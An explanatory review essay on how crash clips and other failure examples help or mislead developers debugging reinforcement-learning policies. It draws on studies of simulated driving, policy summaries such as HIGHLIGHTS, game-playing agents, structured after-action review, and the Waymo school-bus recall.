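# Do concrete failure examples help or mislead people debugging learned policies?

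## Learned policies, failure examples and the steps of debugging

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. A learned policy comes from training rather than being written by hand. Examples include controllers for simulated cars, game-playing agents and language models. People debugging a learned policy usually start from a failure example, which is a single recorded case of the system doing something wrong. A developer watches a clip of a crash or reads a transcript of a bad answer, then looks for the cause and a fix.

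The clip shows a real fault, but it may give the developer a wrong idea of what the fault is, how common it is and how to fix it. Researchers have run few direct experiments on this with learned policies, and most were small, so much of the evidence comes from psychology, ordinary programming and other kinds of AI system.

### A car on a simulated motorway

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, for example, trained a policy to drive a simulated car in highway-env. The simulator includes a motorway task in which, by default, one car drives for 40 seconds on a four-lane road among 50 other vehicles, with one decision per second (Farama Foundation, *Highway*). At each step, the policy receives the positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles and chooses whether to move one lane left, move one lane right, accelerate, brake, or carry on as before.

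The training method is reinforcement learning, which *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) describes as trial and error. The agent acts, the situation changes (partly by chance), and the agent receives a number, the reward, calculated by a formula called the reward function. Over many rounds, training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

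*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard notation. A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One run produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T), the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward function R scores each step, and the sum of those scores is the run's return, G(τ). The policy's quality, J(π), is the average of G(τ) over all the runs the policy might produce. A failure example is a single τ, which is not enough to determine J(π).

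For most tasks in the simulator, Farama Foundation's *Rewards* gives this reward function, where v is the car's speed and "collision" is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise:

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

On the motorway, the speed term rises from zero at 20 metres per second to its full value at 30, and the car also earns points for keeping to the right. The simulator's designers deliberately left out any term for the distance to the vehicle in front. They expect the policy to learn to keep a safe gap during training, because the vehicle ahead could brake at any time. They also rule out negative totals at any step, because a policy that lost points for every second of driving could do best by crashing early.

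After 200,000 training steps the car mostly drove well, but Gajcin and Dusparic still recorded 247 runs that ended in a collision. They define failure as a function F(s) that equals 1 if a failure occurs in state s and 0 if not. Here F marks collisions, but an owner who cares about fuel could choose to make it mark wasteful driving. For each crash they looked back over the last five actions. In practice, a failure example is a recording of this kind. It becomes a counterexample when someone uses it to show that a claim about a system is false. Any one of the 247 crashes disproves the claim "this car never crashes", but a single crash is very little evidence against "this car rarely crashes".

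### Why there is no faulty line to find

A programmer who sees a wrong result may be able to trace it to a line of code and change that line. The motorway policy has no such line because it is a neural network. It has two layers of 128 units, with 16,384 weights between those two layers alone, and no single weight represents "brake".

Faults in deep reinforcement learning programs tend to show up as odd behaviour, with no explicit failure or error message (Bouchoucha, 2024, *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*). Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) describes two further difficulties. Each decision affects later ones, so the mistake may occur well before the crash.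 The environment is also partly random, so the same policy can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next.

The code that runs the training is ordinary software and may contain ordinary bugs. But a crash on the motorway can be traced to such a bug only through the whole training process, and the code may have no bug at all. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reward, the observations, the simulator, the training dataset and the deployment pipeline among the places to check. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to build broken agents on purpose. One has a reward that no longer distinguishes large treasures from small ones. Another, which cools a data centre, has a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. A third is trained on summer weather and has to work in winter, and beside it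 they note "No code bug."

The reward function is especially worth checking. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving and calculated the total reward each would give to a trip where the car crashes halfway to its destination and to one where it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. A policy that drives into a collision under such a reward may therefore have learned what it was trained to do.

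A learned policy has no faulty line of code to edit, so developers usually repair it indirectly, for example by changing the reward and training again. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, adjusting the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Knox and colleagues warn that the result may suit only the conditions in which the team happened to test it.

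Another option is to train the policy further, for instance on the moments when a human expert takes over the controls. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) compares three such methods in a harder version of the motorway task. Errors such as leaving the road still ended about a third of the car's runs early with the best method, and all of them with the worst.

The developer can also leave the network unchanged and add rules on top of it. Tappler and colleagues extract if-then rules from what a policy already does, extend them to situations that should be alike, such as mirror images, and make the agent follow the extended rules that help. Rachum and colleagues report that this raised total reward by up to 273 per cent in a faster-running version of the motorway task, without retraining.

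Failure examples go out of date as a policy is retrained. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot whose developers kept notes on where its policy failed, and had to trim them during training because the early failures had stopped occurring. The notes alone did not fix the failures either. An AI monitor that was given the notes helped steer the robot out of trouble, but the score stayed at zero on eight trials of two attachment tasks. After each rescue, control went back to a policy that could not do the precise step.

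### From one crash to a repair

Between the recording and the repair lie several separate pieces of work, and a failure example can help or mislead at each of them.

1. Someone chooses a case. Out of 247 crashes the developer opens one, perhaps the latest, perhaps the most spectacular.
2. Someone notices a fault. A collision makes this easy. A car that follows too closely and gets away with it has the same fault, and a viewer may see nothing wrong.
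3. The developer forms an explanation, say that the car brakes too late.
4. The developer judges its extent: this stretch of road, or every slow vehicle anywhere?
5. The developer looks for other faults, such as a habit of moving into an occupied lane.
6. The developer makes a repair.
7. Someone checks it, ideally on held-out cases, which are test cases that the person making the repair did not see.

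People return to earlier steps more often than the list suggests. Li and Coblenz observed this among professional programmers (*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, 2026). An error at one step also carries into later ones. Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanation tools will leave the repaired agent worse off than no tool would, by confidently reporting a real symptom that is not the cause. They have designed a test of this hypothesis but have not yet published results.

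The extent of a failure is harder to judge for a learned policy than for a human driver. A person who brakes properly behind a lorry in the left lane will also do so in the right lane, but a policy may not. Tappler and colleagues built their method on the observation that an agent may have learned how to act in one situation but not in its mirror image. Common sense about which situations are alike is therefore an unreliable guide to where else the car will fail.

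A worked example with invented numbers is the easiest way to see what counts as a good repair. Suppose the simulated motorway has a junction where slow lorries join. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second behind a lorry doing 20. If the car's brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs a gap of 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres to slow to the lorry's speed. The policy starts to brake at 8 metres, so the car hits the lorry at a relative speed of about 4.5 metres per second.

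The root cause is the fault whose removal prevents the whole family of failures it produces. Here that is the late braking, which will also cause crashes behind a slow van on the open road and at the tail of a traffic jam. Suppose the developer adds a rule that the car must slow to 20 metres per second near this junction. The car no longer crashes in a replay of the recorded case, so the rule is a plausible repair, which means a change after which the failure example shown no longer fails. But the rule does not reduce the danger from the van or the traffic jam. A correct repair removes the root cause and breaks nothing else. It would make the car start braking at a distance that suits the difference in speed, wherever the car is, and leave the rest of its driving unchanged.

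The condition that a fix break nothing else matters because drastic fixes are easy to find. Gajcin and Dusparic note that a car would technically not have crashed if it had never moved. A parked car, the junction rule and the corrected braking distance all pass the replay, so the developer needs other cases to tell them apart, such as the slow van and an ordinary trip with no hazard.

How far back to trace a root cause is partly a choice. The late braking may itself come from a reward function that gives too much weight to speed and too little to collisions. If so, retraining the car on the old reward could undo a correction to the braking, so it is better to fix the reward. A developer who will never retrain the car can treat the braking distance as the root cause.

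The same distinction is central to a dispute over real driverless cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo told the US road-safety regulator that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed that its cars now handled such scenes better than human drivers. A year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete.

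This looks like a plausible but incorrect repair, and it may prove to be one. But similar failures can have different causes. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account of one case from January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A roadside video would appear to show the old defect, but the causes now included a human mistake. The inquiry concerns a whole driving system, including remote staff, so it is only an analogy for debugging a learned policy.

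### The appeal of examples, and three worries

The case for working from failure examples is strong. A crash that happened counts as a failure even if the developer's theory of the policy is wrong. Failure examples, unlike J(π), can be understood by people with no training in statistics. At least in a simulator, a developer can also check a repair by restoring the situation, holding the other vehicles to their recorded behaviour and running it again.

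Such a check becomes less useful as conditions differ more from the recording. For 89 per cent of their crashes, Gajcin and Dusparic found a changed sequence of actions that avoided the collision in the traffic as recorded. When they let the other vehicles behave differently, those sequences avoided a collision about 85 per cent of the time on average. This result is reassuring about conditions close to the recorded ones, but it provides little evidence about the van on the open road.

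Failure examples may lead people to overgeneralise, concluding from too few cases that a system fails more often, in more situations or for a more general reason than it does. A folder of 247 crash clips is alarming, but viewers can't tell from it how often the car crashes, because the clips would be the same whether the car had completed a thousand safe runs or a million.

Another risk is anchoring, which means staying too close to the first fault found or the first explanation formed. After deciding that the car brakes too late, the developer may blame late braking for every later crash, even when the car pulled into an occupied lane. The developer may also stop looking for other faults once the braking is fixed.

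The last is that people will repair only the case they have seen, as with the junction rule. This is almost the opposite of overgeneralising, because the developer draws too narrow a lesson from the clip. One person can make both mistakes with a single recording, by deciding that the car handles junctions badly in general and then writing a rule for just one of them.

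## How the cases people see are chosen, and what the choice hides

The conclusions a developer can draw from a crash clip depend on how the clip was chosen. A passenger may have sent it in, someone may have drawn it at random from the folder of crashes, or a program may have spent all night trying to make the car crash. The same recording could come from any of these sources, but the sensible guess about how often the car crashes, and where else it will, would differ.

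### Chance, random draws and deliberate search

Often a failure becomes an example because somebody happened to be watching when the policy failed. This usefully favors common failures over rare ones, but viewers miss whatever happens after they stop watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested something similar with three Pac-Man agents they had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. People did worst when the clips were the first ones recorded, and these clips misled them most about the pair with the largest gap in skill. Amir and Amir suspect this happened because the best agent took more risks early in the game. One participant rejected it because they thought its "risky turns" would soon get it killed.

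A random draw from all recorded failures is fairer. If four-fifths of the car's crashes come from late braking, about four-fifths of a large random sample will too. But someone has to record the failures first, and a good policy may run a great many times before it fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. To show that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive it at least 100 million miles.

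Uesato and colleagues instead look for failures on purpose. They trained a simulated human figure to stand without falling and a simulated racing car to get round a track without hitting the walls. With random starting positions, the typical figure fell about once in 110,000 runs. They then trained a second network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting position. The finished figure fell too rarely to provide useful training data, so they used records of earlier versions from the same training process, which fell more often. The search draws a batch of starting positions, runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until the figure falls, which took about 33 runs. For the car, the search needed about five runs to find a failure, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

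This method gives a developer plenty of clips, but it assumes that the finished policy fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work if the failures look nothing alike. It could therefore easily miss a fault that arose late in training.

### The HIGHLIGHTS rule

Developers can also let a program choose the clips. The resulting policy summary is a short selection of clips or states meant to convey how an agent behaves overall. The best-known rule for making one is Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) still used a version of it in *SySLLM* as the baseline for summaries written by a language model.

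The rule relies on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst available action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

With invented numbers, suppose the motorway car is close behind a slow lorry, where the estimated value of braking is 20 and of accelerating is 4, a gap of 16. On an empty road every action might be worth 24 or 25, a gap of only 1. The larger gap makes the lorry case the one worth showing. The program works as follows, with the settings from Amir and Amir's experiments.

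1. Run the agent in the simulator 50 times.
2. Calculate I(s) at every step.
3. Keep the state if the summary has fewer than five clips, or if the state's score beats the lowest score in the summary. In that case the lowest-scoring clip drops out.
4. Save 40 consecutive states around it, including ten that come afterwards, so that viewers can see what happened.
5. Wait 50 states before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.
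6. After the last run, show the five clips that remain.

With these summaries, people's odds of picking the better Pac-Man player were about 12 times as high as with the first clips recorded, and about 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Important moments can resemble one another, though, so a summary can include several near-identical escapes from a ghost. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new state scores higher. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the variant about quadrupled the odds of choosing correctly between the two players closest in skill.

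The rule has serious limitations for debugging. It selects states where the choice of action matters a lot, even if the agent chooses well. For example, it would still select clips of a car behind lorries if the car braked perfectly every time, because accelerating would have been terrible. The rule also ignores how often a state comes up, and Amir and Amir worry that this will lead viewers to give too much or too little weight to particular events. If an agent has many actions to choose from, the worst may be one it would never take, and the gap between the best and worst actions then means little.

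The most awkward problem is that the agent being debugged produces the scores. Suppose the car has wrongly learned that accelerating towards a slow lorry is worth 19, almost as much as braking, which is worth 20. The gap is only 1, so the moment before the crash scores no higher than an empty road. Amir and Amir say that low-quality agents may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important, and propose combining the scores of several agents.

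Results from Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that this matters in practice. For each motorway crash, they tried other actions at the moment the HIGHLIGHTS score picked out, and found one that avoided the crash in only 23 per cent of cases. Trying other actions at the moment when the policy was least certain what to do worked in 53 per cent. In a second task, keeping a simulated tomato plant alive, a different action at the HIGHLIGHTS moment avoided 92 per cent of the failures, but a different action at the least certain moment avoided none. HIGHLIGHTS was designed for summaries, so judging it as a fault-finder is a little unfair, but a developer who starts from its clips can't assume that they contain the decisive mistake.

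Many newer policies don't produce Q-values. For these, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, replace the score with the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. They note that this gap is usually close to a measure of the policy's confidence, so a car that drives confidently into a lorry would score high. Other rules don't use a single-agent score. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes how HIGHLIGHTS summaries of agents with very different ability can look alike if the agents act similarly in the important states. It proposes a method designed to help people tell two policies apart. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers another method that shows landmarks, the intermediate points an agent tries to reach.

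### Eleven summaries of three frogs

The most direct evidence on how selection changes people's judgement comes from Sequeira and Gervasio (2020). *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* trained three agents, two with a built-in defect, to play the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across logs in a river to reach lily pads. The well-tuned agent reached level 4.6 on average. A far-sighted agent, which detected cars from too far away and hesitated, reached level 2.0. The third agent lost 10,000 points for every death in the river but earned only 5,000 for reaching a lily pad, so it learned never to enter the river and never got past level 1.

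Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. Most summaries contained four clips of about five seconds each. Six kinds showed only one type of moment: the agent's best moments (local peaks in its estimate of future reward), its worst moments (local troughs), moments when it was certain what to do, moments when it was uncertain, common situations, or rare ones. Three kinds were split equally between two opposite types, one had a clip of each type, and one was a single longer sequence from a trough to a peak.

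Viewers then rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far the viewers' relative ratings of the three agents were from the agents' real relative performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is as wrong as possible.

| What the clips showed | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worst moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
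| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Best and worst | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Common and rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each type | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence, trough to peak | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Clips of the agents' worst moments, the closest thing here to a folder of failure examples, misled people about both which agents could reach advanced levels and which needed help. Viewers underrated the good agent and thought all three had much the same limitations. When viewers saw common situations, they ranked the agents perfectly on who could reach advanced levels but very poorly on who needed help. Rare situations had the opposite effect. Viewers who saw two clips of each answered both questions well. A more varied summary, with one clip of each of the six types, did badly,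 perhaps because so many kinds of moment confused people.

Viewers also marked the parts of the game where each agent needed practice. For the well-tuned agent, clips of its best moments led viewers almost exactly to the right answer (a distance of 0.01), while clips of its worst moments did not (0.35). For the flawed, far-sighted agent, the worst moments worked better (0.08, compared with 0.47 for the best moments). The better choice of clips therefore depended on whether the agent was good or flawed, which a developer may not yet know. Clips that mixed common and rare situations worked well for both agents, with distances of 0.01 and 0.04.

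No summary worked for the agent that feared water, where the distances ran from 0.44 to 0.80. This may be partly because Sequeira and Gervasio defined the right answer by where the agent died, and this agent never died in the river because it never went in. Cars killed it 3,604 times in 2,000 games, usually from the grass strip where it was stuck. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong. The definition also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 70 per cent of the far-sighted agent's losses.

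I think the water-fearing frog is the most instructive of the three for debugging, because even a complete set of its deaths would contain no example of its real problem. In every clip, the frog would be hit by a car or run out of moves, so a developer working from those clips would probably try to improve how it handles traffic.

Viewers' confidence hardly varied with the type of summary, so they had little sense of when the clips were misleading them. Similarly, in Amir and Amir's first experiment, for one pair of Pac-Man players, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Both studies used members of the public judging simple games. Developers might be more wary, but neither study tested that.

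### How far one failure points

Suppose the motorway car has hit a slow lorry at the junction. One explanation is a narrow fault that causes crashes in ten situations, all at the junction. The other is a broad fault that causes crashes behind slow vehicles anywhere, in 100 situations including those ten. How much the crash favours either explanation depends on how the developer came to see it.

If the developer drew the crash at random from all the car's failures, the chance of drawing this one was 1 in 10 under the narrow fault and 1 in 100 under the broad fault, so the evidence favours the narrow fault by 10 to 1. If two more random draws also land among the ten junction situations, the ratio becomes (1/10)³ to (1/100)³, or 1,000 to 1, because most crashes under the broad fault would happen away from the junction. A single draw from anywhere else would rule out the narrow fault.

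These ratios multiply the developer's starting odds. Someone who first thought the broad fault ten times as likely as the narrow one should think them equally likely after one random failure, and should favour the narrow one by 100 to 1 after three.

The reasoning, called the size principle, comes from Bayesian models of how people generalise from examples. Among explanations that fit the examples, those that cover fewer cases become more probable relative to the others as random examples accumulate. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow this principle more often when told that the examples came from the set in question, though not consistently.

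If the tester picked the junction for an unrelated reason, perhaps because it was on the route of a demonstration, the crash is no evidence of how broad the fault is. Either fault would certainly cause a crash there, so the ratio is 1 to 1. This holds even though a broad fault makes a crash more likely in a randomly chosen situation. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible situations, 100 are dangerous under the broad fault and ten under the narrow one. A random test is ten times as likely to end in a crash under the broad fault, but a crash, once it has happened, is ten times as likely to have been at the junction under the narrow fault, so the two effects cancel exactly.

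Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Uesato and colleagues show that a tester who knew the true probability of failure from every starting position would find a failure fastest by repeatedly trying the most dangerous one. Such a tester could bring back three junction crashes, or 300, whichever fault the car had, so treating them as random draws would produce odds of 1,000 to 1 that the evidence doesn't support. In practice the search is less narrow, but it still favours the starting positions that its predictor rates most dangerous.

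Wherever the first clip came from, the developer can easily check which fault the policy has by running it in one of the 90 situations that only the broad fault covers, such as a slow van on the open road. In this simplified example, a safe run rules out the broad fault and a crash rules out the narrow one. A real policy may crash in a given situation only some of the time, so the developer would need several runs.

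### A found failure is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, with the runs drawn from the conditions the policy will actually face. Searching for failures changes those conditions, so the share of runs that fail during a search can be much higher than the real failure rate. Uesato and colleagues' search made the standing figure fall once in about 33 runs, or 3 per cent of the time, but the real rate was more than 3,000 times lower.

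*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) notes that traditional methods for finding any failure ignore how likely that failure is, and that a search for the most likely failure may not explore the range of ways a car can fail.

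Researchers can recover a failure rate from a search, but only with good records. Uesato and colleagues weight each run by the probability of its starting position in ordinary conditions, divided by its probability under the search. If the search starts the car at the junction 50 times as often as ordinary traffic would, each crash there counts as one-fiftieth of a crash. The average over all runs, with safe ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, provided the search had some chance of trying every start from which the policy could fail. Someone must also have recorded these probabilities, and a clip forwarded by email doesn't include them.

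Gajcin and Dusparic's motorway policy shows what else a selection can hide. It crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, so its failure rate in that simulator's traffic was 24.7 per cent, give or take about three percentage points. They did not publish a breakdown by cause, so the following split is invented.

| | Late braking | Pulling into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 runs (invented split) | 200 | 47 |
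| Clips in the selected set (invented) | 4 | 16 |
| Share of all crashes | 81% | 19% |
| Share of the selected clips | 20% | 80% |
| Crashes that each clip stands for | 50 | about 3 |

A set like this can arise without anyone cheating. Perhaps the developer sorted the crashes by how dramatic they looked, and sideswipes look worse than rear-end collisions. HIGHLIGHTS could produce the same set if the policy had learned that an occupied lane is dangerous but not that a slow lorry is, since the lane changes would then score higher. A rule that aimed for variety might show ten crashes of each type, which would reveal both causes but hide that one is four times as common. Examples can also be selected for other purposes. In a user study with the same policy, Gajcin and Dusparic picked test crashes that could have been avoided in only one way.

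Anyone who watched these 20 clips would reasonably start by fixing the lane changes. If that fix worked perfectly and changed nothing else, the car would still crash in 200 of 1,000 runs. Fixing the braking first would have cut crashes to 47.

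## Noticing that a policy is faulty

A clip can expose a fault only if the viewer sees that something is wrong. This can be hard when there is no crash, because odd behaviour may turn out to be clever. One practitioner quoted in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) said it was difficult to tell a bad decision from one that was "correct but sophisticated".

To test whether concrete cases help, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they usually break an agent on purpose and ask people to identify the broken agent or what is wrong with it.

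### A Space Invaders player that could not see its ship

In the video game Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained two agents to play it in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). One agent was normal, and the other had the part of the screen that shows the ship masked, so it never saw its own position.

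The study used an agent that couldn't see its own ship, a fault chosen because it was hard to spot. An agent that could see only half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. But after 160 million training steps, the agent that couldn't see its ship scored almost the same on average as the normal one.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent playing a complete game. Olson and colleagues told them that one agent had faulty sensors and asked which one. In both videos the agent cleared all the aliens and dodged every bullet, so nobody saw a failure.

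Participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent's game. Beside each was a second picture, in which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a third that highlighted the differences. For half the participants, a neural network had generated the second picture by changing the screenshot as little as possible. The other half saw a real frame from the game. A program had searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, and picked the one whose internal representation in the agent was closest to the screenshot's.

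For every screenshot, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. They then saw a chart of their own answers and chose the faulty agent again. Each group had 30 people.

| | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures: after the videos | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Generated pictures: after the pictures | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Real frames: after the videos | 19 | 9 | 2 |
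| Real frames: after the frames | 14 | 9 | 7 |

Rachum and colleagues cite this study for a rise in correct answers from 57 to 90 per cent. That is accurate for the generated pictures, but with real frames correct answers fell from 63 to 47 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. The original paper says in one sentence that the real frames helped significantly, but its own counts, discussion and conclusion contradict this.

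The poor result with real frames makes the good result with generated pictures more convincing. Both groups had the same questions and the same kind of chart, so a second look at the problem can't explain the improvement by itself.

After seeing the generated pictures, 60 per cent of participants correctly said that the faulty agent couldn't see its ship. Only 17 per cent did so after seeing real frames, not much above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, and nobody had done so from the videos. The real frames probably failed because the closest match was often not very close. Some had many more or fewer aliens, or came from just after the game had restarted. In one example from the faulty agent the ship had moved, which hid the fault people were looking for, whereas the ship never moved in the generated pictures for that agent.

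### Contrasting states and recorded failures

The altered pictures are a kind of counterfactual explanation: they show what would have had to differ for the agent's next action to change. This shows what the agent's choice depends on but not whether the choice was good, whereas a failure example shows what an agent did and the harm that followed.

Suppose a car on a motorway needs 10 metres to slow down behind a lorry but only starts to brake at 8. At 9 metres, it has not yet braked. A contrasting state might show the lorry a metre nearer and the car braking. Together, the two states locate the braking point more precisely than a crash clip would, but a viewer who doesn't know that the car needs 10 metres would see nothing wrong.

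Contrasting states are much better suited to revealing a missing input, because an object the agent can't see never affects its choice. Olson and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that concrete cases can reveal this kind of fault, but it doesn't show that recordings of lost games would have revealed it.

The generated pictures also had a serious defect, in that they rarely led the agents to take the intended action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to make pictures for the same two agents, and then fed the pictures back to them. The normal agent took the intended action in 18 per cent of cases and the faulty one in 17 per cent, about the rate expected from choosing at random among the six available actions. The rate may have differed for the pictures participants saw, because Olson and colleagues used a special rule to choose the intended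 action.

Huber and colleagues think the method still exposed the faulty agent because the method tends to leave unchanged any object that the agent ignores. If so, people reached the right answer from pictures that were often wrong about what the agent would do. Those errors would matter more for late braking, where a viewer has to know exactly when the action changes.

Huber and colleagues' own method produced the intended action more often, in 70 per cent of cases for the normal agent and 53 per cent for the faulty one. They also tested the method in a user study, using three Pac-Man agents that they had trained with different rewards. None of these agents was broken. All participants saw game states picked by a variant of HIGHLIGHTS. Thirty saw only these states, 28 also saw pictures made with the older method, and 23 also saw pictures made with the new one.

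Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each agent. The groups averaged 0.8, 1.18 and 1.65 respectively, out of a possible three points. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the pictures, which could not remove anyone from the group without pictures. Although the pictures helped participants identify what an agent responds to, they made no significant difference when participants had to choose which agent would score more points or survive longer.

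### Seven developers and ten overridden decisions

Wu and colleagues tested seven developers of reinforcement learning systems, who were closer to the intended users. They asked the developers to watch agents drive cars through a simulated town with 150 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and to report abnormal behaviour. The researchers had overridden the agents' decisions at ten moments.

The developers used LangXRL, a tool that hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's action probabilities change. It then writes a short explanation based on the most influential object, for example that the agent saw a pedestrian moving right and braked to avoid them. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether it acts differently. The same developers also used a comparison tool that gave plain-text explanations from a model trained on explanations written by people.

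With LangXRL, the seven developers found 61 of the 70 planted cases (ten per developer), or 87.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues report a rate of 66.2 per cent with the comparison tool, although no whole number of cases out of 70 gives that figure.

The developers also reported 33 decisions that nobody had planted. Other practitioners reviewed these and judged 27 to be abnormal as well, which is encouraging. The other six were false alarms. Wu and colleagues give a misidentification rate of 18.2 per cent, which is six out of 33, compared with 30.7 per cent for the comparison tool. As a share of all 94 reports, the six false alarms would be 6.4 per cent. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of normal decisions that people wrongly report, and nobody can calculate it here without knowing how many normal decisions the developers examined.

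No group watched the driving without explanations, so the study can't show whether recordings with explanations work better than recordings alone. If the developers used the comparison tool first, practice may also explain some of LangXRL's lead.

The planted faults were also unlike most faults in a learned policy. An overridden decision may stand out from the agent's other behaviour or not match the explanation beside it. But a policy that has learned to brake late will do so every time, and its explanation ("I saw a lorry, so I braked") will sound sensible.

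### Better questions about the same recording

What people notice also depends on what they do while watching. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s for reviewing training exercises. A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's goal. The person judging the agent then repeats four steps for each batch of decisions.

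1. Say what should happen next.
2. Watch the agent and describe what happened.
3. Say why it happened, and then look at the agent's own explanation.
4. Say what the agent should have done differently, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them.

Participants said the procedure helped them organise their thoughts. But all of them used it, so there was no evidence yet that it helped people find more faults.

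Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran the missing comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. They recruited 65 people with at least ten hours' experience with strategy games and no training in AI. They assigned 33 by coin toss to use a version of the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched an agent play a simple battle game built in StarCraft II. The researchers told them that the agent would lose and that their main task was to find "problems" in what it did.

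The game paused at two decisions, and both groups saw the same diagram of the agent's planning. It showed some of the actions the agent had considered, their predicted results, and the agent's estimated chance of winning. The diagrams contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that it would face two units of a certain type next round, although the enemy had only one building that could make them, at a rate of one per round.

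| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who followed the procedure therefore found about three times as many bugs. Khanna and colleagues write that these people were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities.

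Precision is meant to be the share of reports that identified a real bug. The low scores, which suggest that most reports were false alarms, overstate the problem because reporting the same bug twice also lowered a person's score. Participants had also been told that anything they thought was a problem was a problem, so some of the other apparent false alarms may have been reasonable complaints about how the agent played.

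The comparison shows that people can learn much more from the same recording if they follow a procedure for examining it. It doesn't show which part of the procedure matters. People using the procedure had to explain the agent's decisions, suggest changes and finish one row of the diagram before starting another. They could also label the problems they found, and they spent longer on the task.

Even so, they missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, although they knew there was something to find, and although Khanna and colleagues had removed large parts of the diagram and exaggerated some bugs that pilot participants had rarely noticed.

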